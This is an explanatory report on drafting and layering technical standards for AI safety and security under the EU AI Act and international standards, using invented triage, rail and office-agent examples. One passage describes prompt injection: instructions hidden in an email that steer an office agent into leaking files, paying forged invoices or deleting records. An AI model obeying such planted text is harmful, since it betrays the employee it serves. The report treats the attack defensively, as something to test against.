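# Writing and adapting technical standards for safe and secure AI across different applications

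## What technical standards are and how they gain force

A technical standard is a written agreement on how to make, test or manage something, so that people who have never met can rely on the same result. Standards set the dimensions of shipping containers, the format of Wi-Fi signals and the load a ladder must bear. ISO/IEC Guide 2, a vocabulary of the field, defines a standard as "a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", which provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) repeats this definition. A company's internal safety policy is not a standard in this sense, because it is neither established by consensus nor approved by a recognized body.

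AI standards cover matters such as how a developer manages risk, documents training data, tests a model and logs what it did in service. A general standard, which standards bodies call "horizontal", is meant for AI systems in all or most applications. A domain standard, or "vertical" standard, covers one sector or product type, such as road vehicles. Organisations mostly adopt both kinds voluntarily, and they can seldom work from the text alone. NIST lists what often has to follow publication: datasets, benchmarks, reference implementations, guidance, and procedures for checking compliance.

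### Who writes standards and how to read one

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the older International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical technology, are both based in Geneva. They publish international standards and share a committee on AI. Their members are national bodies, such as BSI in Britain and DIN in Germany. Europe has three recognised standards organisations of its own: CENELEC for electrical technology, ETSI for telecommunications, and CEN for most other fields. CEN and CENELEC do their AI work in a shared committee, Joint Technical Committee 21. The Vienna Agreement allows European and international committees to work in parallel so that their texts stay consistent.

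The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, publishes standards under its own procedures. Its participants are individuals or companies, whereas ISO's are countries. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a government agency that does measurement research, issues voluntary frameworks and contributes to committees it does not control. Its 2024 plan describes the federal government as one of many participants in a system that the private sector leads.

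The verbs in a standard show which of its provisions are mandatory. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. Take an invented clause for software that ranks emergency patients by urgency: "The provider shall measure how often the model rates a critical patient as non-urgent. The provider should report this figure separately for patients over 80." An auditor can fail a provider that never took the measurement, but a provider that doesn't report the figure separately for patients over 80 still conforms. If a committee member persuaded the committee to change "shall" to "should" in the first sentence, the measurement would become optional too.

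The larger weakness of the invented clause is that it sets no limit on the error rate, which changing the verb would not fix. A supplier whose model misjudges a third of critical patients could comply by recording that figure.

Each part of a standard is also either normative or informative. Normative parts set out what a user must do to claim conformity. Informative parts explain, give examples or suggest methods, and users don't have to follow them to conform. Some documents are entirely informative, such as CEN-CENELEC's planned *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, a guide to how the European AI standards fit together.

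### Safety and security

Safety concerns harm from a system's failure or normal operation, while security concerns harm caused by an attacker. Some people define safety more broadly, to include security. *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop whose participants sorted safety into three kinds: safety with respect to the state of the system (such as a drone never hitting the ceiling), safety with respect to the people who deal with it, and resilience against adversaries. The narrower definition is more practical for someone writing a standard, because the two kinds of harm call for different evidence.

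A safety test usually samples the situations that a system is likely to meet and estimates how often it goes wrong, whereas an attacker looks for the situations in which it fails. Suppose, with invented figures, that a camera system on a train misses one obstacle in 100,000, and that the misses happen when a certain pattern covers the object. That may be an excellent safety result, but someone who knows the pattern and can print it can make the system fail almost every time. A system can also hurt people without being attacked, for example if its makers train it on one hospital's patients and sell it to another hospital.

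One system therefore needs both safety and security standards, and the two can interfere with each other. A security patch changes software that the laboratory has already tested for safety. An override that lets staff stop a malfunctioning machine is also another control that an intruder could use. If separate teams follow separate standards, someone has to check the combined system.

Safety also depends on where a system is used. The workshop participants agreed on this, even though they disagreed about definitions. Alur and colleagues give the example of a robot that spills water, which does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of a person who needs care. Scale also matters, because a fleet of vehicles with the same fault is more dangerous than one bad driver, and software makes it easy for many vehicles to share a fault.

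### How a voluntary text gains force

Nobody has to follow a standard merely because a committee has published it. The pressure comes from outside, by four main routes.

Law is one way technical standards gain force. A legislature can make a standard compulsory by naming it in a statute, or leave it voluntary but give a legal advantage to those who follow it, as the European Union does.

Procurement can give a standard force without legislation. A hospital group or a railway writes the standard into its tender, and suppliers who want the sale comply. A large public buyer can get suppliers across a whole market to adopt a standard this way. But procurement works only as well as the standard the buyer chooses, and a buyer who asks only for a certificate may get one without getting a safer system.

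Contracts and insurance can also give standards force. If a supplier has promised in writing to meet a standard, a customer who suffers from a breach can point to the clause instead of arguing about what good practice was. An insurer can make compliance a condition of cover, or charge more without it. It is hard to say how far this already happens with AI standards. The nearest thing to evidence is a lawyer's forecast about a voluntary EU code of practice on labelling AI-generated content. Mondaq's *The EU’s New AI Transparency Rules*, a legal briefing, suggests that the code may become a benchmark for regulators and customers and warns that transparency failures can lead to contractual disputes.

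The last way standards gain force is through the courts. When an injured person sues for negligence, the judge has to decide whether the defendant took reasonable care, and can compare the defendant's conduct with a published standard. Falling short of the standard weakens the defence, while meeting it helps but, in common-law countries, does not necessarily settle the matter. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radio receivers, although most of the trade did not supply them at the time. The court reasoned that a whole industry can fail to take reasonable care, so a weak standard may give its followers less protection than they expect.

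### The European route

The European Union has the most elaborate version of the legal route. Since 1985 it has tried to limit product laws to essential requirements and leave the technical detail to standards. The EU's 2024 AI Act follows this pattern for "high-risk" systems, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page describes as uses that can pose serious risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. EN 18286, on quality management, can serve as the example because it is the first standard to complete the whole route for this law.

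The process begins when the European Commission asks the European standards organisations to write standards, specifying the legal provisions the standards should support, the kind of document it expects and the target dates. CEN and CENELEC accepted the request for AI.

A working group of the joint committee then writes the draft, and national delegations supply the experts. EN 18286 addresses Article 17 of the Act, which requires the provider of a high-risk system (roughly, the company that puts it on the market) to run a quality management system. This consists of procedures for design, testing, data, monitoring after sale, and reporting serious incidents.

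The draft's Annex Z maps its clauses to articles of the law, and independent consultants appointed by the Commission scrutinise this mapping. Bisconti and Galisai want it traceable clause by clause, because a vague map weakens the legal protection the standard is supposed to give and invites litigation. The mapping cannot be taken for granted. BSI (2026) compared the duties in Article 17 with two established international standards, ISO 9001 for general quality management and ISO/IEC 42001 for AI management. It found nothing in either about reporting serious incidents or communicating with the authorities, and it noted that users of ISO/IEC 42001 can select among its controls. A company could therefore be certified to both standards and still not meet all of the Act's requirements.

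The draft then goes to enquiry, where the national bodies collect comments on it. The committee revises the draft, and the national bodies vote on the final text. DIN (2026), for example, opened a German and English version of the draft to public comment for two months.

A successful vote produces a European standard, but the standard has no special legal effect yet. Smith, in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*, points out that the organisations could in theory adopt a text that is "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong". To guard against this, the Commission reviews the substance of each published standard against the Act and puts the reference forward for the Official Journal, the Union's legal gazette, only if it is satisfied, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Lawyers call publication there "citation". Arthur Cox's *Horizon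 Scanner* (2026) records that the Commission has cited EN 18286, and Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date it took effect.

Once a harmonised standard is cited, it carries a presumption of conformity, which means the law presumes that whoever follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Citation changes the burden of proof, but the provider must still comply with the law. Bisconti and Galisai explain that without a cited standard, every provider would have to devise its own proof of adequacy and defend it line by line, and assessors would receive evidence in a different form from each provider.

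The presumption applies only to what the standard covers, and even the first case is not fully settled. Under *Article 40*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the presumption for high-risk systems extends to the requirements in Section 2 of the relevant chapter, which concern the system itself. Article 17 is in Section 3, among the provider's duties. Arthur Cox nevertheless tells providers that EN 18286 gives them a presumption of conformity with Article 17, and the Commission plainly intends this.

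Certain product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product, without an outside body, if it has applied harmonised standards. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act known as the Digital Omnibus, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI keeps that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all the requirements in Section 2. Applying EN 18286 alone is not enough, because it covers the quality system, not the Section 2 requirements. Lawmakers postponed those requirements to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards were late, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

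A manufacturer may use one family of standards to show that a product is safe and another to show that it is secure. The Digital Omnibus confirms that a high-risk AI system also covered by the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements once it satisfies the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates the first standard supporting that Act to 18 November 2026.

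### Three applications

From here on, this report uses three systems as examples. They are composites, not real products, and they differ in almost everything a standard has to address.

The hospital triage model reads the symptoms, vital signs and notes of patients arriving in an emergency department and proposes how urgently each needs a doctor. Its user is the triage nurse, who has perhaps a minute to disagree with it. At worst, the model rates a patient with sepsis as non-urgent, the patient dies in the waiting room, and the same error recurs in every hospital that bought the product. The likely attacker is a criminal group that has broken into the hospital's network to extort money and can alter or block the ratings. A milder threat is patients who learn which words move them up the queue. The AI Act applies directly to medical devices such as this model, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*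 explains. The Act also lists emergency triage separately as a high-risk use. If a system qualifies on both grounds, the Digital Omnibus requires the provider to follow the assessment procedure in the product law.

An obstacle detector on a train monitors the track with cameras and laser sensors, and either warns the driver or brakes by itself. The worst case is a collision at speed with people or a vehicle at a level crossing. False alarms are also harmful, because emergency braking throws standing passengers to the floor and drivers who get frequent false warnings learn to ignore the true ones. A vandal or saboteur beside the line can attack the detector without a computer, by setting up a decoy or disguising a real obstruction. Rail belongs to a second group of products, which the AI Act does not govern directly for most purposes. The European Parliament and Council expect rail law to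 adopt corresponding requirements "in due course", so a standard's citation under the AI Act does not by itself bind or protect the detector's maker.

The office agent is a language model with access to an employee's mail and to software tools for the calendar, file store and payment system. The employee may have no technical training and will not watch each step. The agent could send confidential files to a stranger, pay a forged invoice or delete records before anyone notices. Anyone who can send an email can attempt an attack without breaking into the system, by hiding instructions in a message that may steer the model as if they had come from its user. This is called prompt injection.

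This third system may fall outside the high-risk rules. When legislators amended the Act, they made clear that software meant solely for user assistance, automation or convenience does not perform a safety function. But classification depends on purpose, so the same agent would move into a high-risk category if it were used to sort job applications. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* briefing, the Commission's draft guidelines also treat linked agents as a single system when their joint actions serve a high-risk purpose. A standard for ordinary office agents will have to get most of its force from buyers, contracts, insurers and courts.

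A standard's legal force does not guarantee much about the AI system itself. A supplier of the triage model could write every procedure that a quality management standard requires, appoint the responsible people, keep perfect records and still ship the model it would have shipped anyway. Bisconti and Galisai reasonably argue that a legal duty remains a general principle until someone breaks it down into tasks, documents and checks, and that good records let outsiders notice when a system gets worse and hold the provider to its claims. But records help patients only if someone acts on them. What makes a standard change the system rather than only the paperwork?

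## Choosing what the standard should demand

A standard can make several kinds of demand about the obstacle detector, which must not miss a person on a level crossing. It can dictate how to build the detector, limit how often the detector may miss people, require its maker to run a safety programme, prescribe a test without a pass mark, or require the maker to argue that the detector is safe enough. Most standards mix several of these demands, and the mix determines how much the committee has to know in advance and how much an auditor can find out later.

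### Five kinds of requirement

A prescribed design requires the product to have a particular feature. An invented example is "The detector shall combine two sensors that work on different physical principles." To write this, the committee must know that the feature makes trains safer and expect that to stay true for as long as the standard is in use. Compliance is easy to check, because an inspector can open the housing and count the sensors. But the clause does not change as technology improves, so it would ban a single new sensor that outperformed the pair. A product can also have the required feature without being any safer. If a standard requires the office agent to ask for confirmation before every payment, an employee who gets forty requests a day will soon approve them without reading them.

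A performance requirement states how the system must behave, in terms that can be checked by measurement. Under ISO and IEC drafting rules, committees should prefer performance requirements to design requirements wherever possible, because they leave engineers free to find better solutions. Performance requirements also take the most knowledge to write. The drafter needs a measurable quantity that tracks the harm, an acceptance threshold (the value at which a system passes or fails), and a description of the operating conditions (the users, inputs, environment and tasks for which the system must meet that threshold).

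*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) shows how these questions arise for robustness, a system's ability to keep performing when its inputs change. One could define a robust model as one in which small changes of input cause small changes of output, but a requirement would have to specify which changes, which output, and how stable that output must be. The choice of metric also depends on the use. A video filter for children should block some harmless films rather than let a harmful one through, while a shop looking for thieves may accept false alerts if it catches most thieves. Tamponi and colleagues point out that Article 15 of the AI Act, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, sets objectives without metrics or thresholds. China, by contrast, has set numerical requirements for generative AI services.

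Checking performance takes a lot of work, since the tester needs representative data and has to repeat the tests when the model changes. A performance requirement fails if the measured score doesn't track the harm, or if suppliers tune their systems to the test.

A process requirement concerns what an organisation does, such as keeping a register of hazards and reviewing it after every incident. The drafter needs to know how competent organisations work, but not what a safe detector looks like. An auditor can check compliance by reading records and interviewing staff, often without running the product. This makes process requirements easy to apply across industries, but it also means an organisation can carry out every step and still reach a bad decision.

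A committee may agree on how to measure something but not on what result to require. It can then publish a common test method without a pass mark and leave buyers, insurers or regulators to judge the results. Checking a product costs as much as running the test, and nobody has to defend a threshold. The method does little if nobody reads the results, and it misleads if suppliers learn to do well only in the test. European carmakers did this with the old laboratory test of fuel consumption, and the gap between the official figures and fuel use on the road grew. A method also has to be specific enough to give comparable results. Tamponi and colleagues describe ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, a technical report on the robustness of neural networks, as no more than an overview of assessment methods. Two suppliers could pick different methods from it and produce figures that buyers could not compare.

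Finally, a standard can set a goal and require the developer to show that the system meets it. The developer does this with an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles, works this way. This approach suits new technology because the committee only needs to know what a convincing argument must cover, not how to solve the problem. But reviewing the argument is slow and requires scarce experts, who may disagree.

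The argument can also merely confirm what everyone already believes. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case, prepared a few years earlier, had missed the dangers it should have caught. The people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had been in service for decades.

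### When process requirements are the reasonable choice

Committees sometimes write process requirements because they can't agree on anything better, but there is also a respectable case for them. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer made it in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), which draws on rules for food safety, industrial accidents and pollution.

A firm's work can be divided into planning, acting and output. A management-based rule intervenes in how the firm plans, a technology rule in how it acts, and a performance rule in what it puts out. The regulator can set a performance limit if it can measure outputs at a reasonable cost, or prescribe a technology if firms are similar enough for one prescription to suit them all. If outputs are hard to measure and firms differ, the remaining option is to make each firm study its own hazards and control them.

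In food safety, for example, nobody can test every can of fish for bacteria, and a cannery and a slaughterhouse go wrong at different points. Regulators therefore require each plant to find the steps where contamination could enter, set limits for those steps and monitor them. They give the plant this task because its staff know the production line better than any inspector does.

The three example systems therefore call for different kinds of requirements. Process requirements suit office agents well, because one company's agent books rooms while another's pays invoices, and no single figure captures the harm they might do. Train detectors are more alike, and testers can measure their misses on a test track, so a standard that demanded only procedures from their makers would be hard to defend. The triage model falls in between, because a hospital can count the critical patients the model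 rated as non-urgent, but only after doctors have established who was critical.

The argument from food safety is weaker for AI in one respect, because it depends on the firm understanding its own production. The developer of a large neural network often can't explain why the network fails on certain inputs, and a supplier that buys its model from another company knows even less. Planning therefore has to include testing to find out what the firm doesn't know.

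Coglianese and Lazer also recognise that a firm may write a plan and change nothing. Massachusetts, one of their cases, required companies to draw up plans for using fewer toxic chemicals but did not require them to carry the plans out. A drafter should therefore decide whether a clause requires a plan, its execution or a result. Field studies have produced mixed evidence on whether management-system standards improve results.

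### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main international management-system standard for AI. Management-system standards consist mainly of process requirements for running an organisation. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same structure as ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, so a company already certified to those standards can extend its existing management system to cover AI.

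The company must work out which AI activities the system covers, adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities and provide competent staff. It must set its own criteria for acceptable risk, assess its AI risks against them and decide how to treat them. It must also assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and societies. It must repeat these assessments at planned intervals, audit itself, report to top management and correct any problems it finds.

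An annex lists 38 controls, ranging from data quality and event logs to the handling of suppliers. The company compares its measures with this list and writes a "statement of applicability" that gives a reason for every control it adopts or leaves out. One control requires it to document how it will verify and validate an AI system, and the criteria it will use. The standard doesn't supply those criteria, so a triage supplier that documented a limit of "no more than 10% of critical patients rated non-urgent", and then achieved 9%, would have met that control.

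NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) covers similar ground but contains no mandatory requirements. It groups its recommended outcomes under four functions: govern (policies and accountability), map (the context and the people affected), measure, and manage (acting on the results). It gives measurement more attention than most management standards do. NIST recommends that organisations choose metrics for the most significant risks, test before deployment and regularly afterwards, and document the risks they cannot measure. But it expressly declined to prescribe how much risk is tolerable. Because the framework is voluntary and has no certification scheme, buyers learn very little from a supplier's claim to follow it unless they ask for the measurements.

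### What EN 18286 requires and which article it covers

EN 18286 resembles ISO/IEC 42001 in form but has a narrower purpose. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry that reproduces the opening of the October 2025 draft, defines quality as the fulfilment of regulatory requirements. According to a note, this differs from ISO 9001, where quality also includes meeting customers' expectations. Under the EN 18286 definition, a triage model that breaches the EU AI Act would be of poor quality even if nurses liked using it.

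The draft requires the provider to identify the legal requirements that apply to its systems, decide which systems the quality management system covers, and write a strategy for compliance. The strategy must cover the quality management system, the essential requirements for the product, monitoring after sale, serious incidents and data management. Later clauses deal with design and development, verification and validation, suppliers, changes to the system, and the correction of failures. An annex on consulting people about their fundamental rights is informative, meaning that it sets no requirements.

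In the strategy, the provider chooses how to demonstrate compliance with each essential requirement. It may use harmonised standards that the Commission has cited, common specifications, other standards, or its own technical solution. CEN gives the example of a company that makes AI fall detectors and uses an in-house solution based on a detailed risk assessment of that use. EN 18286 requires the company to choose and document a solution, but sets no limit on how many falls a detector may miss. The provider also sets its own "quality objectives", which must be measurable.

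CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The table in the standard's Annex ZA sets out how far it supports Article 17, so a provider needs to check the table for exceptions before claiming conformity with the whole article.

The Section 2 requirements, for which EN 18286 gives no presumption of conformity, are in Articles 9 to 15:

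- Article 9: risk management
- Article 10: data and data governance
- Article 11: technical documentation
- Article 12: record-keeping
- Article 13: transparency and information for deployers
- Article 14: human oversight
- Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

The boundary is easy to miss because a quality system touches all these subjects. For example, Article 17 requires the provider's quality system to include a risk management system, but Article 9 sets out what that system must achieve. CEN and CENELEC are preparing a separate standard for risk management, EN 18228. Similarly, a procedure for reporting serious incidents helps satisfy Article 17, but if a patient dies, the provider must still make the report that Article 73 requires.

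### Whose risk the standard manages

In its brief on the standards the AI Act needs, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, objects to building on international management-system standards. It argues that these existing standards focus on risks to the organisation, while the Act concerns risks to people.

Whether the triage supplier assesses risks to itself or to patients can change its decisions, even if it keeps an excellent risk register either way. Suppose it finds that its model often underestimates how urgently elderly patients with sepsis need care. A manager assessing risks to the company will count lawsuits, lost sales and bad press, and may find that insurance covers most of the losses, while one assessing risks to patients will count deaths, which insurance doesn't reduce.

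The objection applies to ISO/IEC 42001 only in part. Companies that follow it have to consider consequences for individuals and societies as well as for themselves. But they identify risks in relation to their own objectives and set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so a company can accurately record a harm to patients and still accept it. EN 18286 addresses the objection more fully. The draft that CEN reproduces defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, and its definition of harm covers health, fundamental rights, property and the environment, but not lost profit. This changes what the provider has to look for, although the definition alone doesn't establish when to stop a release.

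Defenders of management-system standards reply that product requirements can't work without process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) comes close to this argument when it presents the standard as one of the first building blocks, with risk management, cybersecurity and logging among the areas to follow. This is a strong argument, because a measured error rate describes one version of a model on one set of test data. Somebody has to keep the test data out of the training data, notice when a supplier changes a component, repeat the test, and withdraw the product if it fails. Without procedures for all this, a product that meets a threshold on the day of the test may not meet it later.

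But the reply justifies process requirements only as part of a set. Until the standards for Articles 9 to 15 are ready, a provider can have the procedures in place but no agreed figure to meet. Drafters can reduce this problem by requiring the provider to base a decision on what it records. For example, a clause might read: "The provider shall set a maximum error rate before testing begins, and shall not release a version that exceeds it." The provider would still choose the number, but could not wait for the test results and then declare them acceptable.

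### Testing the choice on the triage model

Suppose a committee has to choose between five clauses for the triage model and checks how each would treat two products. The figures are invented. Model A misses (rates as non-urgent) 11% of critical patients over 80 and 0.5% of younger ones. Model B misses 1% of both groups. One critical patient in ten is over 80, so Model A misses 1.55% overall. Doctors regard Model B as safe and Model A as dangerous.

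| Invented clause | Dangerous Model A | Safe Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Design: the model shall show its confidence beside each rating | Passes, and shows high confidence in its wrong ratings | Fails, because the supplier removed the figure after nurses in a trial trusted it too much |
| Performance: the model shall miss no more than 2% of 200 critical patients | Passes about four times in five | Fails about one time in twenty |
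| Process: the supplier shall keep a risk register and review it every quarter | Passes, with the danger to older patients listed as "accepted" | Fails, because its five engineers fix faults quickly but keep no register |
| Test method: the supplier shall publish the miss rate by age group on a shared set of cases | Passes, and publishes 11% for patients over 80 | Passes, unless it needs readings that the shared cases lack |
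| Assurance case: the supplier shall argue that the model is safe enough for the hospital | Passes if the reviewer accepts trial data from a hospital with few old patients | Fails if the supplier has good evidence but argues badly |

Any clause can pass the dangerous model or fail the safe one, but the drafter can reduce only some of these errors. The performance clause allows a miss rate of 2%, or four misses in 200 patients. Model B, the safe one, will miss two on average, but it will sometimes miss five by chance and fail. Model A, the dangerous one, will miss about three on average, so it will usually pass, because the overall miss rate hides its worse results for older patients.

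The committee can fix this by applying the 2% limit to each age group. With 20 patients over 80 and 180 younger ones, that allows no misses in the older group and three in the younger. Model A now passes only about one time in ten, but Model B fails more than one time in four, since a single miss among the 20 older patients is enough. The committee can avoid this by paying for a larger test. With 2,000 critical patients in the same proportions, Model A has practically no chance of passing, and Model B again fails about one time in twenty.

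A larger sample would not fix the design clause or the process clause, because neither depends on how many patients the model misses. The test-method clause shows Model A's weakness most clearly, but still allows a hospital to buy the model. The assurance case can cover dangers that no sample includes, such as a new disease, if the reviewer thinks to ask about them.

A sensible standard for triage would therefore combine them. It would require the supplier to identify the patient groups at risk, repeat the test after every change to the model, and provide an argument about whatever the test cannot include. It would also fix a common way to measure misses and set a limit for each group. A committee writing for every use of AI could draft most of this, but people who know emergency medicine would have to choose the 2% figure.

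## Dividing the work between a general standard and domain standards

Suppose a committee set one requirement for every use of AI: "A detector shall have a sensitivity and a specificity of at least 95%." Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a detector flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it doesn't flag. A laboratory can measure both, but how far a user can trust an alarm also depends on how common real cases are. The table shows this for 100,000 cases.

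| Share of real cases | Real cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19,000 of 20,000 | 4,000 of 80,000 | 83% |
| 0.1% | 95 of 100 | 4,995 of 99,900 | 2% |

In general, if p is the share of cases that are real, the share of alarms that are right is sensitivity × p, divided by the sum of sensitivity × p and (1 − specificity) × (1 − p). When real cases are rare, false alarms far outnumber correct ones. For 83% of its alarms to be right when only 0.1% of cases are real, the detector could flag only about one harmless case in 5,000 instead of one in 20, a limit 250 times stricter.

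The first row could describe an emergency department where one arrival in five is critical, and the second could describe a filter that checks the office agent's mail for hidden instructions (both rates are invented). The nurse would find the alarms useful, but the employee would see more than fifty false warnings for every real one and would soon ignore them all.

The committee also can't usefully set one required share of correct alarms for every application, because the harm from errors varies. An alarm that is right 2% of the time is worth acting on only if a missed case does at least fifty times as much harm as a false alarm. That may be true in triage, where a false alarm takes ten minutes of a doctor's time and a miss can kill. On a train, the same alarm would be unacceptable, since fifty needless emergency stops for each real obstacle would injure passengers and lead the railway to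 switch the detector off.

Bisconti and Galisai reach the same conclusion by looking at how people use AI. They argue that most AI is a component, and that the risk depends on how operators read its output and how false alarms affect their trust. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) adds that scientists have not agreed on acceptable error rates across domains. CEN and CENELEC are preparing technical reports on accuracy for computer vision and for language tasks, but according to the paper, even these are unlikely to settle which errors matter most in a given use.

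### A general standard with blanks in it

Bisconti and Galisai propose writing the standard in layers. The general standard defines the elements that every application can share, which are the vocabulary, the risk management process, the families of tests and the format of the evidence. It also marks places, which they call "hooks", where a profile specifies the metrics, operating conditions and thresholds for one use.

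For example, a general standard on robustness could define tests for unfamiliar inputs, behaviour under stress, and calibration (whether a model that reports 80% confidence is right 80% of the time). A clinical profile would refer to those tests and set the minimum sensitivity and specificity for triage at stated rates of illness, which addresses the problem in the table above. It would also require good calibration in each demographic group. A rail profile could use the same tests with different limits, and laboratories could use the same tools and staff for both.

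An invented hook might read:

"The provider shall measure how often the system misses the target event and how often it raises a false alarm, under the operating conditions in the applicable profile. The provider shall show with 95% confidence that neither rate exceeds the limit in that profile. If no profile applies, the provider shall set the conditions and limits before testing and publish them with the results."

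Three profiles could complete it as follows, again with invented figures.

| Blank | Hospital triage model | Obstacle detector on a train | Office agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target event | A patient who needs a doctor within ten minutes, in the judgement of three emergency physicians | A person or vehicle on the track ahead | A message with hidden instructions to pay, send or delete something |
| Operating conditions | Adult emergency departments where 5% to 20% of arrivals are critical | Speeds up to 160 km/h, by day and night, in rain, fog and snow | Mail from outside the company, with access to files, calendar and payments |
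| Limit on misses | 2% in each age group | 1 in 10,000 encounters | 1% of the attacks in a test set that the laboratory renews every quarter |
| Limit on false alarms | 15% of non-critical patients | One needless emergency stop per 100,000 km | One ordinary task in 200 |
| Who could agree the limits | Emergency physicians and regulators of medical devices | Railways, drivers and rail safety authorities | No obvious group |

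The units differ as well as the numbers. A triage model rates one patient at a time, so testers can calculate the percentage of non-critical patients it flags. A train camera records a continuous scene with no natural count of harmless cases, so the rail profile uses false alarms per kilometre. If the general standard had required a percentage, the rail committee would have had to invent a denominator.

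The general drafter also has to check what a shared phrase would require in each domain. To show "with 95% confidence" that a miss rate is below 1 in 10,000, for example, a tester needs about 30,000 encounters without a miss. No railway will stage that many, so the rail profile would have to specify when recorded or simulated encounters count.

### Who should fill the blanks

The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024) would leave more of this to the provider. The brief, which gives its authors' views and not necessarily the Commission's, favours a small number of core standards that apply across sectors, with requirements for particular sectors or types of system "when necessary". It accepts that standards may not be able to set accuracy thresholds for every high-risk system. It says the general standard should set the criteria a provider must follow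 in choosing metrics and thresholds, and the evidence needed to show that they suit the risk.

Tamponi and colleagues read the brief as allowing sector provisions only where strictly necessary. They think a text can hardly be both generic and precise enough for each use. They point out that the Commission went further in its formal request, saying that standards should specify requirements for particular domains where relevant and offer at least a range of technical options.

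Both sides want a general standard that leaves out the 2% limit for triage. They disagree over whether the supplier or a sector committee should set that limit. The supplier knows its product best, but it also gains most from a lenient limit.

Without a few general standards, committees for hospitals, railways and banks would each write their own clauses on logs and test data, and a laboratory would have to learn all three sets. But a general standard creates duplication if a sector already has rules on managing risk. DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's trade association, claims in its press release *AI omnibus* (2026) that a typical small manufacturer saves up to €600,000 in its first year by avoiding double assessment under the AI Act and machinery law. This is a lobby group's upper figure, derived from a study for the German AI Association, so it is better read as a maximum than as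 a typical saving.

The European Parliament and Council maintain in the law amending the Act that the Act's requirements complement product law without duplicating it, because they address risks such as bias and unpredictable model behaviour. Even if the duties don't overlap, a firm could still bear the cost of writing two risk files and paying two assessors. The amending law therefore lets firms build the AI assessment into the risk and quality systems they already run.

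General standards are better than domain standards at preventing gaps. Committees tend to form around established industries, so someone who invents a camera to detect children drowning in swimming pools may find no committee that covers it. A general standard covers that product from the start, if only loosely. But layering domain standards on a general one can create a different gap. Bisconti and Galisai warn that the sector authority and the digital technology authority may each assume that the other is checking a particular control. They recommend that the two cooperate and train each other's staff.

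The effect on small firms depends on how many markets they sell to. A company with one triage product benefits from a ready-made limit because it doesn't have to hire a statistician to choose the limit and a lawyer to defend it. A company of the same size that sells a camera module for trains, cranes and hospital beds would have to buy and follow three profiles. The few core documents that the JRC prefers would suit that company, provided they are clear enough to use without a consultant.

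A single committee may be slower than twenty because it has to satisfy everyone. The JRC reported in 2024 that experts had struggled to agree even on the scope of new standards. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), over 1,000 experts contribute to the European work on AI standards. Sector committees can't complete their profiles until the general standard defines the hooks. After that, they can work in parallel and change a threshold without reopening the text that everyone else uses.

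On balance, the layered scheme is better, but a profile is worth writing only where errors can kill or ruin people and some group has both the data to choose a limit and the standing to defend it. Elsewhere, the fallback in the invented hook, with its duty to set limits before testing and publish them, is a reasonable start.

### How older fields divided the work

Safety standards for machinery come in three tiers. A type A standard, ISO 12100, sets out concepts and a method of risk assessment for all machines. Type B standards each cover one hazard or one safeguard across many machines, such as safe distances or two-handed controls that keep an operator's fingers out of a press. Type C standards cover one kind of machine, such as industrial robots. If a type C standard differs from a type A or type B standard, the manufacturer follows the type C standard, because the committee that wrote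 it knows the machine.

That rule helps only if the type C standard is good. The European standard for earth-moving machinery, EN 474-1, did not ensure that drivers could see people near the machine well enough, and in 2015 the Commission excluded its visibility clause from the presumption of conformity. For AI, a committee could limit this danger by letting a profile tighten the general requirements freely but relax them only with published reasons.

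Type C standards also fell behind the type B standards they cited. ISO 13849-1, a type B standard on the safety of control systems, replaced EN 954-1 in 2006, but many type C standards still referred to the old text. Partly for that reason, the Commission let manufacturers rely on EN 954-1 until the end of 2011. A second type B standard, IEC 62061, covers much the same subject but uses a different scale. ISO and IEC tried to merge the two and gave up.

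IEC 62061 is based on IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic systems that perform a safety function in any industry, such as shutting a valve before a tank overflows. IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels, and the people who know the plant work out which level each function needs. For functions in continuous use, the levels range from fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours to fewer than one in 100 million. Committees adapted this approach for process plants in IEC 61511, for nuclear power in IEC 61513 and for railways in the EN 50126 family.

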